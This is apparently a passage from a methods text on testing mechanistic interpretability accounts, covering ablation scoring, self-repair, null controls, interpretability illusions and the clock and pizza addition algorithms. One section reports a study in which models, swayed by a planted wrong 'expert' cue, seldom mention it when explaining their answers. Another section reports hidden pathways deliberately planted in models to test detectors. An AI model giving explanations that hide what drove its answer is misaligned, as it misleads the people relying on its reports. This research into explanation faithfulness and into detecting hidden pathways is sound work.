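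Wang and colleagues used a similar comparison to show that the duplicate token and induction heads in GPT-2 small pass on where a repeated name first occurred, rather than which name it is. Ablation had shown only that the later S-inhibition heads depend on their output. The researchers therefore patched in outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from two kinds of prompt. Outputs from prompts with an altered position signal reduced Mary's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

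A full prediction for the patch with the altered position would cover more than Mary's lead:

- The S-inhibition heads should write a different position.
- They should still attend mainly to the second "John", because they depend on earlier heads mostly for the information they collect there, and much less for where they look.
- The name movers' attention should shift from Mary towards John, by an amount stated in advance.
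- The name movers should still copy whichever name they attend to.

The second and fourth items are the quantities that should stay the same, and both are downstream of the intervention, so it could have affected them. Heads in earlier layers can't respond to a later change, so finding them unchanged provides no evidence. For the third item, Wang and colleagues found that the position and name signals together accounted for the whole average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names. An account that includes this finding implies that removing both signals should leave the attention about equal. If the name movers still attended clearly more to Mary, the account would be missing a signal.

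### How the method changes the score

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small changes to the method, each a reasonable choice.

Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of the heads, raised the score substantially. The published circuit is a set of connections at particular word positions, so the closest test ablates connections and takes those positions into account. The median score on that test was well over 100%. Ablating with values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, although the difference was not statistically significant for connections. Ablating at every word position also lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the isolated circuit put John ahead.

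The score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the network's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538%, because the network's lead on the second prompt is so small. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the per-prompt percentages and got substantially higher scores, with some prompts scoring tens of thousands of per cent. The published circuit therefore matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts, and a report should include the spread of scores across prompts.

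A compiled network shows why no single ablation method is correct. Its program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter "x", so an attention head needs each character's position. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so resampling leaves that information intact and the connection that supplies it looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the same connection look essential. Earlier researchers judged three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and none recovered it fully, but all three used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit, every method recovered it perfectly.

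They advise choosing the ablation to fit the question. Zero ablation is appropriate if an account should explain why GPT-2 small produces a name at all, and mean ablation is better if it should explain only which name the model produces. The choice also affects how circuits rank, as Geng and colleagues later showed in comparisons where the worse of two circuits often got the higher score.

This sensitivity can also serve as a test. Someone who understands the letter-counting program can predict that zero ablation will make one more connection necessary, and say which one. If an account fits under one ablation method but doesn't explain why the score changes under another, it is missing something about what the ablated parts supplied.

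### Self-repair

In the three-step account of GPT-2 small, the name movers write the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of them, Mary's lead over John should have mostly disappeared, but it fell by only 5%. The backup name movers, the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the removal, had taken over. Before the removal, four of them behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, one copied John from his first mention, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

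Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that other layers compensated for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole cause.

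Some self-repair happens because a later component suppresses the answer less after an earlier one is removed. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The negative name movers behave like this, because they have less to suppress once the name movers no longer promote Mary. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares each later head's contribution before and after the removal, and attributes 39% of the total repair to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate by a different mechanism.

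Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text. A head's *direct effect* (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without help from later components. If nothing compensated, ablating the head would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. They therefore define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On average over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair, and the pattern held across several model families and sizes.

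Part of the repair doesn't involve any other head or neuron. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the final activations by a factor *S* that measures their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so *S* falls to *S′* and every remaining contribution grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

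Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation can change the scale so much that removing a helpful head *raises* the correct logit.

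A small group of neurons does much of the repair, and the group changes from token to token. When one head in Llama-7B was removed, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, offset at least 10% of the loss in over 40% of the cases studied. But in a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. The total amount of repair also varies. On some tokens the network barely compensates for losing a head, and on others it does better without the head.

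Rushing and Nanda found that, on more varied text, the backup heads copied names even when no head had been ablated, so they may not be reserves. The backup heads also began copying names in the John and Mary prompts when they received the activations that normally reach the name movers. One explanation is that each layer improves on the current guess and does whatever work remains. On this account, the name movers come first and usually leave nothing for later heads to do. If the name movers are ablated, later heads can still act on the signal that a name is needed. Rushing and Nanda call this explanation speculative, and note that the model doesn't seem to compensate when previous token and induction heads are ablated.

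A complete account has to predict this compensation. It must specify which heads act as backups, what triggers them, and how much they will contribute. To test it, the researcher ablates the name movers twice, once with all later components and the scaling factor held at their original values, and once with everything later free to respond. The account should predict Mary's lead in both cases and which heads produce the difference between them.

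Self-repair is less serious when the goal is only to find the important parts. It is usually incomplete, and a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Errors are more likely for parts near the threshold for inclusion.

### Null controls

Inserting almost any foreign activation disturbs a computation, so an intervention can have a real, repeatable effect that has nothing to do with the variable in the account. A *null control* is a second intervention that matches the real one as closely as possible but leaves out the variable under test. The evidence for the account is the difference between the effects of the two interventions. Wang and colleagues' patch with new names in the same positions was a null control. It put foreign activations into the same heads without changing the position, and it had very little effect.

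Eftekharizadeh required such controls in a study of how models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question began with "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. This cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked why they had chosen X, two of the models mentioned the expert in less than 2% of their explanations and the third in 6.4%. Even when an explanation doesn't mention the expert, the cue might still affect the computation that produces it. Eftekharizadeh examined three kinds of evidence for this effect, each with its own control.

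The first claim is that a few components carry most of the cue's effect. These components might matter for writing any text, so the control is a random set of components of the same kind, from the same layers and with similar general importance. In an independent check, the leading components recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as the random ones, below the threshold of 2 set beforehand.

Another test moves activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. If this changes the explanation's next-word probabilities, the activations may have carried the cue, but activations from any other run might have the same effect. The controls therefore use activations from a run in which the expert named a different option, and from one with a neutral sentence of the same length. The original activations shifted the output by 0.194 and those with the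 different cue shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was independent of which option the expert named.

The last is a direction in the activations from which one can read the option the expert named. The network may contain this information without using it. One control is a random direction that matches the typical spread of the activations. The other is a direction fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for the option named in each cue.

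The direction gave its strongest result in Llama-3.2-3B. It captured the differences between cues on new questions with an *R*² of 0.95, and erasing it had a clearly larger effect than erasing the random direction. But the scrambled-label direction produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so the result failed the rule fixed in advance, which required that share to be reliably below half. The effect was also only about 0.28% of what changing the cue itself would do.

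Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, so erasing two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edits based on real and scrambled labels were similar in size, so edit size doesn't explain the failure. However, scrambling the labels also changed which options the procedure compared, so the match wasn't perfect.

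A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass the control when Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation along the cue direction with its value under the other cue. But the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, and a larger edit could have a larger effect whatever it represents. Passing the control is therefore necessary but not sufficient to establish the causal claim.

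The controls failed, so the claim is "not established" under Eftekharizadeh's rule for failed tests. The explanations might still depend on the cue, for example through an encoding that a single direction can't capture.

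## When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce the predicted answer, pass its null control and still mislead. The altered state may be an *off-distribution state*, one the network doesn't reach on ordinary inputs, and it may have opened a route to the answer that the network never normally uses. The result is then true of what the network can be made to do, but not of how it works in use. (S2 Hacking, where running a circuit alone gave it a hint about the answer, was a related case.)

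### A patch along two idle components

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values and combines them:

$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = 0,\qquad h_3 = x,\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and *h*₃ passes the value from one to the other. The value *h*₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. The value *h*₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero on every input, so they call it *dormant*.

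Researchers often replace only the part of the activations that lies along one direction *v*, a list of numbers with length 1. If *h* holds the activations on the base input and *h′* those on the source input, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

The direction *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) weights the disconnected and dormant values equally. Patching along *v* from a run on input 5 (the source) into a run on input 1 (the base) replaces the base state's component along *v*, 1/√2, with the source state's, 5/√2. This adds the difference, 4/√2, along *v*, which raises *h*₁ and *h*₂ by 2 each.

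| What the researcher replaces | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Only the part along *v* | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch along *v* makes the network give the source input's answer for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. It also passes a null control, since patching from another run on the same number changes nothing. But it works by using the variation in *h*₁ to push *h*₂ to a value that no input produces. Replacing both *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their full values on the source input has no effect.

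### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Real networks have many disconnected directions. In each feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed into a 768-dimensional output, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in which the neurons can vary have no effect on that output.

Makelov and colleagues studied the block in layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that read those heads' position signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this block. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues' method for learning rotations, to find a direction in the block that appears to carry the position. They did the same for the last token's full activation vector after layer 8, which all later layers read. They tested both directions on names and templates that the search had not used.

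| What the patch replaces | Share of Mary's lead removed | Prompts where John comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Block 8: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Block 8: the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Block 8: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| After layer 8: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| After layer 8: the same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
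| After layer 8: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching along one direction in the block removed nearly half of Mary's lead, but swapping the whole block slightly increased it. After layer 8, all three patches had similar effects, as one would expect if the network normally reads the position there. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search was not finding something the block had learned.

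The same thing happened with factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along directions in the feed-forward blocks could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part of those directions eliminated the effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that this kind of patch is roughly equivalent to a popular method of editing facts by adjusting a block's weights. This equivalence may explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

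### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions will be common in feed-forward blocks but reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how a network spreads information over its neurons. They point out that the copying network can equally be described as computing *x* − *x* + *x*. On that description, *v* carries one copy of the input, the direction (1/√2, −1/√2, 0) cancels it, and *h*₃ carries another copy, so patching along *v* changes a genuine copy of the input.

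Makelov and colleagues agree that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the toy network. But they object that in a language model, nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating parts would have to contain such a cancelling pair, which they find implausible.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because in the toy network it rejects the direction of *h*₃, which is the right answer. That direction has a disconnected part too, since raising *h*₃ by 2 while lowering *h*₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part, patching from 5 into 1 moved the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, or 20% of the full effect.

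That figure depends on whether what remains of the direction is rescaled to its original length. Wu and colleagues left it short. They say in a footnote that restoring its length would make the result worse, but in this network it brings the output back to 5. It does the same for *v*, because the network has only one output, so every direction that affects it reduces to the same one once the disconnected part is removed. Without rescaling, *v* keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than *h*₃. The test therefore can't separate the two directions here either way, though it has more information to use in GPT-2, where a block writes 768 numbers.

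Wu and colleagues make two objections to the evidence from real models. The first is that patching the block in layer 8 changed which name the model preferred on at most 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can change by a large fraction when the probabilities barely move. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a signal in GPT-2, so one that reliably shifts the lead by half matters even if it rarely reverses the answer. The second objection, which seems right, is that each direction in the factual recall experiment was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, which finds only a way to return the source's answer.

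The remaining dispute is mostly about what to call a direction that works through variation the network normally ignores, and how much the real-model results prove. The measurements are less controversial. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 4% accuracy in the block and 70% after layer 8, close to the original results. Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). For anyone testing an account of GPT-2 small, the −8% matters more than the label, because replacing all of the block in layer 8 should have reduced Mary's lead if the block normally passed on the position.

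### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Interventions other than patches along learned directions also create unnatural states. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three methods in language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two kinds of input, replacing activations with their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and interchanging activations along learned directions. All three produced states that lay further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states did.

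Patched states are hard to keep within the set of natural states. If the natural states fill a disc, for example, combining the horizontal position of one point on its edge with the vertical position of another can give a point outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates prevents this.

They call a divergence *harmless* if later computation ignores it, for instance because it lies in directions that don't affect later layers, or because it changes the size of a value when only the sign matters. It is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a unit or circuit inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a network has four inputs feeding three hidden units, each of which stays at zero unless its input is positive. The network answers A if the units' total is above zero and B otherwise. The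 researcher tries to change the answer from B to A by adding the average difference between the classes.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed in turning a B into an A, and both give totals that occur naturally, so nobody could tell them apart from the output. But the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on all the natural inputs, while the second works through the unit that a real A uses.

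A hidden pathway can also do damage that doesn't show up at once. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third answer, C, and a value supplied by the context. The edited network still answered A when that value was below 0.75, but it answered C when the value was between 0.75 and 1, which the unedited network would not do. They call this a *dormant behavioural change* and note that ruling it out would require testing every context.

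Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Activity that cancels out before it reaches the next layer is harmless to a claim about what that layer receives, but it could invalidate a claim about what each neuron contributes.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues penalise divergence while the intervention is being learned. For each interchange they average natural activations from inputs where the account's variables have the values the patched state should have. Call this average *h*<sub>CL</sub> and the patched state *ĥ*. The training loss is then

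$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

where *L*<sub>answer</sub> penalises wrong answers, the terms in brackets penalise distance and difference in direction, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. On a small artificial task, a version that looked only at the relevant directions cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it learned transferred better to classes left out of training.

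Grant and colleagues don't present the penalty as a solution. It reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The version that improved transfer has been tried only in simple artificial settings. The researchers also had no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, attempt to supply one. Their test, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*, looks at what happens after the intervention:

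1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later feed-forward neuron at the last token, separately for each answer.
2. Make the intervention and note the answer and its lead.
3. Repeat the intervention while forcing those neurons to stay within their ranges for that answer.
4. Divide the loss of lead by the model's typical lead on ordinary prompts.

In the network with three hidden units, this would hold unit 3 at zero. The first edited B would lose its whole total, and the second would lose nothing.

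To find out whether the test works, Liu and Chen needed interventions whose true mechanism they knew. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". They added hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds just above anything the benchmark prompts produce, so the models' answers to those prompts stayed the same. After a successful intervention, they switched the pathways off. If the answer flipped, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

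Some of the planted pathways push individual neurons outside their normal ranges. The *in-range* pathways instead spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each one within its normal range, so only the combination is abnormal. In the same way, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 45 kg are each unremarkable, but unusual in the same person. The table gives the chance that a wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range in the table covers the averages for the different models, tasks and types of pathway.

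| Score | Neurons leave their ranges | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural state, where the edit was made | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards nearby natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be *closer* to natural states than genuine successes were, so using distance to tell the two apart often worked worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small, ordinary-looking edits change the decision, whereas the genuine mechanism often needs a larger edit. This difference may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways.

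Learned interventions were especially likely to succeed for the wrong reason. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the "he" or "she" task with the more visible planted pathways present, 81 to 100% of the successful interventions got most of their lead from those pathways. On GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when they barred the search from the directions that carry the genuine signal. Fewer interventions then succeeded, but at least 92% of those that did still relied on the planted pathways.

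In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical lead under the test. This suggests that few relied on pathways of the visible kind, since the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of the planted ones. But it caught at most 2.6% of the in-range pathways, so those could still be common. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on "is" or "are" exceeded the threshold when Liu and Chen barred the search from the main signal. They call these cases candidates because a later layer's reaction to the forced neurons could also have reduced the lead.

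The test covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token. It would probably miss the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in block 8, because that direction acts on the attention of the name movers. Planted pathways also don't show how often similar ones arise in training.

### Checking a successful intervention

No single measurement settles whether a success is genuine, but several inexpensive ones catch different errors.

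1. **Measure the distance from natural states.** Compare the altered state with its nearest natural neighbours, and use the distances between natural states as a baseline. Do the same in later layers. A large distance is a reason to investigate, but after Liu and Chen's results a small one is no reason to stop.
2. **Measure the size of the edit.** Divide it by the usual difference between natural states that differ in the variable. An edit several times larger than that tests a change the network never makes.
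3. **Repeat with a weaker edit.** At half strength, the first B in Grant and colleagues' example goes back to being a B, because unit 3 no longer reaches its threshold, while the second B still becomes an A. This check misses the toy network, where half the patch along *v* gives 3, exactly as half the patch to *h*₃ does.
4. **Use a second method.** Replace the whole component, which exposes both *v* and the direction in block 8. Or find the direction another way. Makelov and colleagues calculated which change after layer 8 would most shift the name movers' attention between the two names. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction they had learned from the model's answers, against about 0.03 for random directions.
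5. **Check the intermediate steps.** If a direction carries the position of a name, the S-inhibition heads should write to it, and patching it should move the name movers' attention before it changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues confirmed that these heads write to the direction after layer 8. Look also for later units that leave their normal ranges, and try the edit in other contexts in case it has a dormant effect.

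### When an off-distribution response still counts

Some accounts cover states that never occur naturally, such as an axon under voltage clamp or GPT-2 small without its name mover heads. How the system behaves in such a state is still evidence for or against any account that covers that state.

An intervention that puts a network into an unnatural state tests only what the explanation claims about that state. Someone who knows the weights of the copying network can predict that the hidden values (3, 2, 1) will give 5. The correct prediction supports the claim that *h*₂ counts double in the output, but not the claim that *v* carries the input in normal use. Liu and Chen likewise accept unnatural activity when the claim is only that a direction is *sufficient* to control a behaviour, which may be all someone needs to steer a model.

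The prediction sheet should therefore state which artificial states the account covers. Otherwise researchers could dismiss every failure as off-distribution.

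## Side-effect tests

A side-effect test checks whether an explanation predicts effects of the mechanism that play no part in the behaviour. Researchers can usually look for these effects without intervening on the network, which avoids the unnatural states that make interventions hard to interpret.

Side effects are informative because the task doesn't require them. Every account of how a system multiplies has to predict the right answer, but accounts can differ on how long the work takes, which mistakes are likely and what is left over at the end. A sodium channel's gating charge is evidence of this kind. It isn't required for the nerve impulse, but a channel that opens by moving charged parts must produce it.

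A byproduct helps test an account only if some rival account doesn't imply it. Craver also counts heat and glucose use as possible byproducts of producing the past tense of a verb. Nearly any account of how a brain does this implies both, so neither would help us choose between accounts.

### Timing and mistakes

Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, compares two ways to multiply. Repeated addition computes 24 × 15 by adding fifteen 24s. The school method of partial products multiplies digit by digit and adds the results. Repeated addition takes longer as the multiplier grows, so 24 × 95 takes more than six times as long as 24 × 15. With partial products, both problems need four single-digit multiplications, and the work increases substantially only when a number gains a digit. The time a system takes is therefore evidence of which method it uses, even though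 the time is not part of the answer.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this kind of evidence part of a general standard for comparing systems. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also carry out the same algorithm. He looked for signs of strong equivalence in how response times and errors vary from problem to problem. But he warned that response times can also depend on what people know. For example, people take longer to imagine travelling between distant points on a map than between close ones. This might be because of how mental images work, or only because people know longer journeys take longer and imagine them accordingly.

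Geary, Widaman and Little (1986), in *Cognitive addition and multiplication*, applied the method to mental arithmetic. They timed 100 people on simple and complex sums and products, and found that the same parameters modelled the times for both operations. They concluded that people work through complex problems column by column and retrieve each column's result from memory. They also claimed that addition and multiplication share one memory network, based partly on finding no significant difference between the two operations. This is weaker evidence than a difference that one account predicts and another rules out.

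Researchers can learn little from how long a transformer takes to produce a single answer, because the number of layers is fixed. If the model writes out its working, they can count the tokens instead, though the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Errors and logits are usually more useful. Errors can be very specific. For example, a child who answers 25 to 52 − 37 probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

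### Side effects and collateral effects

People also use "side effect" for the unintended damage an intervention does. This collateral effect is evidence about the intervention more than about the mechanism. For example, removing an attention head rescales the remaining contributions. An account of the head's role doesn't have to explain this rescaling, but a prediction about the ablation has to allow for it.

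The simplest way to tell whether a side effect comes from the mechanism or from the patch is to look at a run with no intervention. In the example of recalling France's capital, if the mechanism raises the logit for Rome, the increase should also appear in that run. If it appears only after a patch, the patch may have caused it.

Sometimes an intervention makes a side effect easier to see, as in the networks below, and the researcher then has to separate the side effect from the intervention's own effect.

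### Two ways to add on a circle

Addition modulo *p* is ordinary addition that wraps round at *p*, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo *p* = 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. They compared transformers with ordinary attention to transformers with fixed attention, which gives every token equal weight whatever the input.

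Before it does any arithmetic, a transformer turns each number into a list of values called an *embedding*. In both of the networks that Zhong and colleagues examined closely, the embeddings placed the numbers around circles:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. With *k* = 1, the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the circle once, in order. With *k* = 3, they go round three times.

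The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described in a network with ordinary attention, adds the angles of the two numbers. To do so, it has to multiply coordinates of one embedding by coordinates of the other:

$$\cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb = \cos w(a+b)$$

$$\cos wa\sin wb + \sin wa\cos wb = \sin w(a+b)$$

The result is the point for *a* + *b*. The network compares it with the point for each possible answer *c*, which gives the logit

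$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is highest when *c* is the right answer.

Attention can supply the multiplication because its weights depend on the input. Fixed attention can't, and Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network with fixed attention uses another method, the *pizza* algorithm. It starts by averaging the two embeddings:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

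The average lies inside the circle at half the needed angle, or in the opposite direction if its cosine factor is negative. The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to find which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the average falls in.

It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from the network's ordinary neurons. The useful fact is that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate and subtracting therefore doubles the angle and removes the ambiguity about direction:

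$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\left(\left|\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right|-\left|\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right|\right) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b)$$

The same steps with the axes turned by 45 degrees give the matching sine. Comparing the result with each possible answer then gives

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The approximation is crude. At *t* = 22.5°, for example, the left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0.71. Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks use a more complicated version.

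The two logits differ by the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. This factor doesn't depend on *c*, so it scales every candidate's score equally and can't change which candidate scores highest on that circle. It appears because averaging two points on a circle gives a short vector when they are far apart. With *k* = 1, the factor is 1 when *a* = *b* and about 0.03 when *a* − *b* = 29. The table gives the score of the right answer, 30, for four sums.

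| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 15 + 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 + 8 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 29 + 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 30 + 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

Both formulas rank 30 first every time. The clock formula always puts the right answer 0.0057 ahead of the next-highest answer, but the pizza formula's lead falls to 0.00015 for 30 + 0, small enough for minor errors elsewhere in the network to reverse it. If *p* were even, some pairs of numbers would be exactly opposite each other on the circle, and the pizza method would fail on them completely. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

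Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles. The three main circles in the network with fixed attention have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When *a* − *b* = 29, their factors are about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so the first and third circles still give a clear signal when the second gives almost none.

### Measuring the trace

In the network with fixed attention, the logits for the right answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as expected, while those of the network with ordinary attention had no visible dependence on it.

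Zhong and colleagues then made the pattern clearer by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. As a collateral effect, the first network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, but the errors were systematic, with accuracy dropping to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. When they did the same to the other network, its accuracy didn't vary with *a* − *b*. The dependence on *a* − *b* was already present in the first network before the intervention, so the intervention exposed the side effect rather than creating it.

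With one circle isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in all 205,379 logits of the network with fixed attention, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas share most of their content, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variation even in logits that followed the pizza formula exactly. Its score of 75% therefore doesn't imply that the network is partly a clock.

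To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. *Gradient symmetricity* asks whether the two inputs affect a logit in the same way. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is a list of how much the logit changes when each number in the embedding changes slightly. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the gradients for the two inputs, over a set *S* of inputs and candidate answers:

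$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

An ideal pizza scores 1, because it uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. For an ideal clock, the gradients of the logit with respect to the two embeddings have angles *w*(*c* − *b*) and *w*(*c* − *a*). Their similarity is cos *w*(*a* − *b*), which averages zero over all pairs.

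*Distance irrelevance* asks how little the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. Let *L*<sub>i,j</sub> be the logit of the right answer for inputs *i* and *j*. The measure divides the average spread among pairs with the same difference *d* by the spread among all pairs:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_d \text{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

An ideal pizza scores 0 because the difference completely determines the logit. The score is undefined for an ideal clock, which gives every right answer the same logit, so both spreads are zero. A real clock's score therefore depends entirely on how it departs from the ideal.

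| | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with fixed attention is close to the ideal pizza on both measures. The other network is clearly not a pizza, but its symmetricity of 33.36% is well above the ideal clock's zero, so the clock formula doesn't fully describe it. Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza and use high symmetricity only to rule out the clock.

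"The Clock and the Pizza" also describes networks trained with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the measures changed fairly sharply from values typical of the pizza algorithm to values typical of the clock algorithm. In wider networks, this change happened at a higher level of flexibility. Some networks in between may use the pizza algorithm on some circles and the clock algorithm on others.

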